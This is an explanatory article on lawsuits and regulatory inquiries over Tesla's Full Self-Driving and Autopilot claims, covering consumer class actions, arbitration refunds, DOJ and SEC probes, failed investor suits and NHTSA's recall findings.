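The appeal judges did not consider whether the Hardware Statement was true, and Musk has since made it harder to defend. On the call about Tesla's 2024 results, he said the company would have to replace the Hardware 3 computer for customers who had bought FSD. He called this "painful and difficult" and said he was "kind of glad" that not many people had bought it. In August 2025, Electrek wrote that Tesla had confirmed Hardware 3 cars would not achieve unsupervised self-driving.

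Hardware 3 is newer than the equipment Musk was describing in October 2016. If it needs replacing, the older equipment can hardly have been enough. A free upgrade would reduce a buyer's loss, but it would not make the original claim true. In the remarks Lin quoted, Musk promised to "get it done" but gave no date.

LoSavio's engineering expert, Vince Socci, goes further and says that Tesla's sensors perform poorly in bad weather on every version of the hardware. LoSavio also has evidence that Tesla never applied for permission to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in California, although it told buyers on its website that self-driving depended on regulatory approval. According to *In re Tesla*, Tesla submitted no expert rebuttal to Socci's view that the same proof would apply to every car. Lin used this evidence only to decide whether one trial could settle the question for everyone, so a jury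 could still side with Tesla.

Even if LoSavio wins on the hardware issue, he could recover less than the full refund he wants, because a jury might give some value to automatic parking or traffic-light recognition. If the jury decided that his $3,000 FSD package was worth $1,000, he would get $2,000 back. Tesla also argues that he sued too late, more than five years after he paid. He says he discovered the alleged fraud only in April 2022, and that Tesla's statements about regulatory approval had hidden a technical failure.

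### Refunds by other routes

In an earlier American case, Tesla agreed in 2018 to put more than $5 million into a fund for buyers who had paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot in 2016 and 2017 and then waited for its features. Individual payments ranged from $20 to $280, so even the largest was less than 6% of the price.

Arbitration has produced at least one much larger refund. Marc Dobin, a lawyer in Washington State, won back the $10,000 he had paid for FSD, and the arbitrator ordered Tesla to cover nearly $8,000 in arbitration costs. A buyer in arbitration has to prove only his or her own case, so what other customers saw is irrelevant, but those customers get no refund from the award.

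Lin and Ehsan assumed that few people would sue alone over a software package because the legal costs would be too high. Tesla's arbitration clause weakens that assumption a little. As Gilliam recorded, a buyer must first write to Tesla and wait up to 60 days for a solution, but Tesla then pays all the arbitration association's fees, and the hearing takes place in the buyer's home city or county. The clause also allows an individual to go to small-claims court. California's limit there is $12,500, which would cover the $8,000 LoSavio paid but not the peak price of $15,000.

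In Australia, the law firm JGA Saddler brought a class action against Tesla in the Federal Court in 2025. The suit claims that the cars lack the hardware for full self-driving, and it also includes complaints about sudden braking and battery range. Australian class actions can proceed without a judge's certification, so the court can consider who saw which advertisement later in the case. Buyers will still have to connect their losses to what Tesla told them.

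European owners of older hardware have also made claims. They had paid for FSD long before the Dutch regulator approved a version of it in April 2026, and Musk's admission about Hardware 3 applies to their cars too. A Beijing court heard a consumer suit over the software in 2026. Chinese consumer law allows a buyer who proves fraud to claim three times the price on top of a refund, which can make a single owner's case worth bringing.

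## What have US federal authorities and investors done about the claims?

Federal prosecutors could seek criminal penalties over Tesla's self-driving claims, while buyers can sue only for money and an end to the advertising. The Justice Department began examining the claims in 2021, according to reporters' anonymous sources. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, reportedly took an interest too. By early December 2026, neither agency had publicly charged Tesla or Musk over the claims, settled with them or announced that it had closed an inquiry. Investors have also sued, and they lost the only case decided so far.

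### The Justice Department inquiry

Most public information about the purpose of the inquiry comes from unnamed sources. On 26 October 2022 Reuters, citing three of them, reported that prosecutors in Washington and San Francisco had opened a criminal investigation more than a year earlier, after a series of deaths involving Autopilot. According to the sources, the prosecutors were examining whether Tesla had misled consumers, investors and regulators with unsupported claims about its technology, and were considering charges against the company or individual executives. One source did not expect a quick decision, partly because the Justice Department had two other Tesla investigations open.

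Two days earlier, Tesla had told investors in a quarterly report that it had received no request from the department on any topic since May 2019. In *Tesla may have hidden a federal criminal investigation into its self-driving tech*, Hetzner (2022) wrote that Tesla may have concealed the investigation, or that prosecutors may have kept it secret from the company while they built their case.

Tesla confirmed part of the story three months later. In a filing of 31 January 2023, it disclosed that the department had asked for documents about Autopilot and FSD, according to the Associated Press's *Tesla just got hit with a DOJ subpoena over its self-driving cars* (2023). That October, in a quarterly report that Teslarati quoted, Tesla wrote that the requests included subpoenas, which are legally binding. Tesla did not give the reason for the requests in either disclosure.

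In May 2024, Reuters' *In Tesla Autopilot Probe, US Prosecutors Focus on Securities, Wire Fraud* reported, again from unnamed sources, that investigators were exploring whether Tesla had committed wire fraud by misleading consumers. Two of the sources said that investigators were also looking at possible securities fraud against investors. One source said that prosecutors were still far from a decision, partly because Tesla had handed over so many documents. Reuters could not determine which statements prosecutors were reviewing, so its report does not establish whether any particular video or post was under criminal investigation.

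In 2023 Tesla linked the Justice Department's requests directly to Autopilot and FSD, but its later disclosures are less specific. Its 2025 annual report lists agencies that send it requests, including the Justice Department and the SEC, and separately lists topics, including "Autopilot and FSD Capability and Robotaxi", so a reader can't tell which agency asked about which topic (Tesla, 2025). Its April report for the first quarter of 2026 uses the same wording (Tesla, 2026).

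Both reports repeat the January 2023 filing's statement that, to Tesla's knowledge, no agency in any ongoing investigation has concluded that wrongdoing occurred. This is weak reassurance, because prosecutors don't normally share their conclusions with a company before deciding whether to charge it. The vaguer wording could mean that the inquiry has become inactive, or only that Tesla's lawyers wanted a shorter paragraph. The Justice Department often drops investigations without an announcement, so its silence is not evidence that Tesla is guilty or that it has been cleared.

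### The SEC's interest

The evidence about the SEC is weaker. Bloomberg reported in January 2023 that the agency was looking at Musk's role in shaping Tesla's self-driving claims. Reuters reported in 2024, citing a single source, that the SEC was investigating what Tesla had told investors about driver assistance. The SEC declined to comment. It can bring only civil cases, in which it may seek fines or ask a court to bar someone from running a public company.

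The SEC sued Musk in January 2025 in a case unrelated to self-driving. The agency alleges that he waited too long to disclose his growing stake in Twitter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Attempt to Dismiss SEC Twitter Stake Lawsuit* (2026).

If the SEC or prosecutors brought a securities case over FSD, the harder part would be proving that someone lied. They would probably have little trouble showing that FSD mattered to investors. Tesla reported 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions for the second quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier, and one of the twelve operational milestones in Musk's 2025 share award is 10 million active FSD subscriptions.

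### What the 2016 video could prove

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of one of its cars driving through traffic. The caption said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and was doing nothing while the car drove itself. Musk shared the video on social media, writing that the car drove with "no human input at all". In 2022 a Tesla engineer testified, in a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, that the company had intended the video to show the technology's potential. The engineer said it did not accurately portray what the system could do at the time, Reuters reported.

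That testimony would help a prosecutor show that the video was misleading, but it would be less useful for proving an intent to deceive. Tesla could argue that it meant the video to demonstrate where the technology was heading. The caption makes that argument harder because it states, in the present tense, that only the law required a person in the seat. If whoever approved the caption knew that the car also needed him for technical reasons, they knowingly approved a false claim about what the car could already do.

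A prosecutor would therefore need evidence of what particular people at Tesla knew in 2016. Daniel Richman, a Columbia law professor and former federal prosecutor, told Reuters the department would probably look for it in internal communications. Barbara McQuade, a former US attorney in Detroit who has prosecuted car companies for fraud, also thought investigators would need something like black-and-white evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead.

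Tesla's warnings to drivers would be central to its defence, because telling every owner to stay ready to take over is evidence that the company wasn't trying to hide the need for a driver. But the warnings also show that Tesla knew its cars needed one. A prosecutor could compare a warning from 2016 with the video's caption and ask why owners and viewers were told different things about the same technology.

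The video's age is another obstacle. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a wire-fraud charge, so they could hardly build a case in 2026 on the original posting alone. They might still use it as background to a longer scheme that included more recent statements. Tesla also kept such videos in its website archive, where Reuters found them in 2024.

### When is a failed forecast a lie?

Many of Musk's best-known claims are predictions, which are harder to prosecute than the caption. Tesla's lawyers wrote in a 2022 court filing that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". Musk has admitted to being too optimistic and, as Hetzner noted, has said that false dawns fooled him. He has also often qualified his claims. In October 2022 he called FSD "pretty close" but not "quite ready" to drive with nobody behind the wheel.

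Suppose an executive announces that his company's cars will drive unsupervised within a year, just after his engineers have told him they need five more. If he privately agrees with the engineers, he is lying to his customers. If he sincerely believes he can push them to finish in a year, he has shown poor judgement but has not committed fraud. The public sees the same announcement and missed deadline in both cases. A long run of missed deadlines makes sincerity less plausible, but a jury would still want to know what he had been told before each promise.

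US courts also tolerate a good deal of sales talk, or "puffery". When Musk said in 2016 that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver, the word "probably" gave him some protection, but the caption on the video was unqualified.

### The investors' suit that failed

On 27 February 2023 investors filed a proposed class action in California for people who had bought Tesla shares over the previous four years. Two benefit funds for employees of Oakland County, Michigan, became the lead plaintiffs and accused Tesla and Musk of misrepresenting the safety, capability and development of the technology. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case on 30 September 2024, as Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* reported.

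The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' lawsuit on 2 December 2025 in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The judges divided the disputed statements into three groups and found that the investors had not adequately alleged that any of them were false or misleading.

| Statements | How the investors read them | Why the judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
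| Safety | The cars drive themselves more safely than people do | Tesla said the system needed "a fully attentive driver", so Musk was comparing drivers who had it with drivers who did not |
| Capability, such as "capable of zero intervention drives" | The cars are already fully autonomous | The phrase does not suggest that, and Musk said he still had to intervene |
| Timeline | Full autonomy will arrive on a schedule that Musk had no honest basis for | At least four of the eight statements were opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved them |

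For their claims about the timeline, the investors relied partly on letters that Tesla and California's DMV exchanged about the company's plans in late 2020 and March 2021. The judges said the letters could not show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. Tesla had told the DMV that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that his schedule was impossible.

The investors also failed to show intent. Under a federal statute, their complaint had to include facts that made fraud at least as likely as an innocent explanation. They pointed out that Musk was deeply involved in the engineering, but could not identify anything he learned there that contradicted his public statements. Two confidential witnesses described things they had seen, but the investors only speculated about what Musk knew. Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the technology might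 take longer than planned.

Both sides tried to use Musk's purchase of Twitter in their arguments. *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that the investors argued he needed a higher Tesla share price to pay for it. The judges thought he had an ordinary reason to sell shares, because he needed cash for the purchase. He had also sold after the disclosures that the investors said revealed the truth, although he would have done better to sell before them if he had been trying to profit from a deception.

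The judges' reading of the safety statements is generous to Tesla but reasonable, since investors can be expected to read a company's warnings along with its boasts. The Munich appeal judges similarly took context into account. The ruling in the investors' case does little to help Tesla in LoSavio's suit, because the judges did not discuss the hardware promise at issue there.

Outsiders also can't infer much from the ruling about what prosecutors might find. US law generally prevents investors from demanding a company's internal documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so these investors had to show what Musk knew without seeing his emails. The Justice Department can subpoena documents, and Tesla has given it a large volume of material. But prosecutors would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the one the investors failed to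 meet.

*9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges refused to rehear the appeal. The court closed the case on 29 December 2025. One of the three judges, Daniel Bress, also sat on the panel that undid LoSavio's class action ten months later. Both decisions are unpublished.

### A second attempt in Texas

Another shareholder, Denise Morand, had already sued in federal court in Texas on 4 August 2025. Her proposed class covers people who bought Tesla shares between 19 April 2023 and 22 June 2025, starting about two months after the California period ended. The defendants include Musk, Tesla's finance chief Vaibhav Taneja and his predecessor Zachary Kirkhorn. According to CFO Dive, the complaint accuses them of concealing "significant risk" in the company's autonomous-driving technology. The complaint also covers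 Robotaxi, the ride service Tesla launched in June 2025.

Morand's side filed an amended complaint in February 2026, and Tesla asked the court to dismiss it on 20 April. Tesla argued that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California, according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*. No ruling on the request appears to be public.

Judge Robert Pitman does not have to follow the California result, because Texas is in a different federal circuit. He may still find its reasoning persuasive, especially for claims about when full autonomy would arrive. A court could more easily test statements about how a working Robotaxi service performs, because it can compare them with the service's records. Morand would still have to prove intent or recklessness.

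### The FTC and the road-safety agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most direct authority over deceptive advertising of any US agency, and it can stop a misleading claim without proving intent. In 2018, the advocacy groups Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog asked it to investigate the name "Autopilot". In August 2021, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made a similar request that also covered "Full Self-Driving". The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against Tesla over either name since.

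The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force a carmaker to recall a defective car, but it has no general power over what the company calls its products. Its investigators reviewed hundreds of crashes in which Autopilot was on and identified 14 deaths and 54 injuries. They found "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, Reuters reported. In its closing report of April 2024, NHTSA added that the word "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much.

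Tesla disputed the findings but agreed in December 2023 to recall more than two million cars. The remedy was a software update with stronger alerts for inattentive drivers, and Tesla kept the Autopilot name. NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024 to check whether the update had worked.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot issue binding orders, has concentrated on how Tesla monitors drivers. It listed poor monitoring as a contributing factor in a fatal 2018 crash in California and recommended a better system. It also wanted Tesla to limit Autopilot to places where the software could operate safely. In a 2021 newspaper interview, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the name "Full Self-Driving" "misleading and irresponsible". The Associated Press reported that by January 2023 Tesla had not responded to the board's recommendation on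 monitoring.
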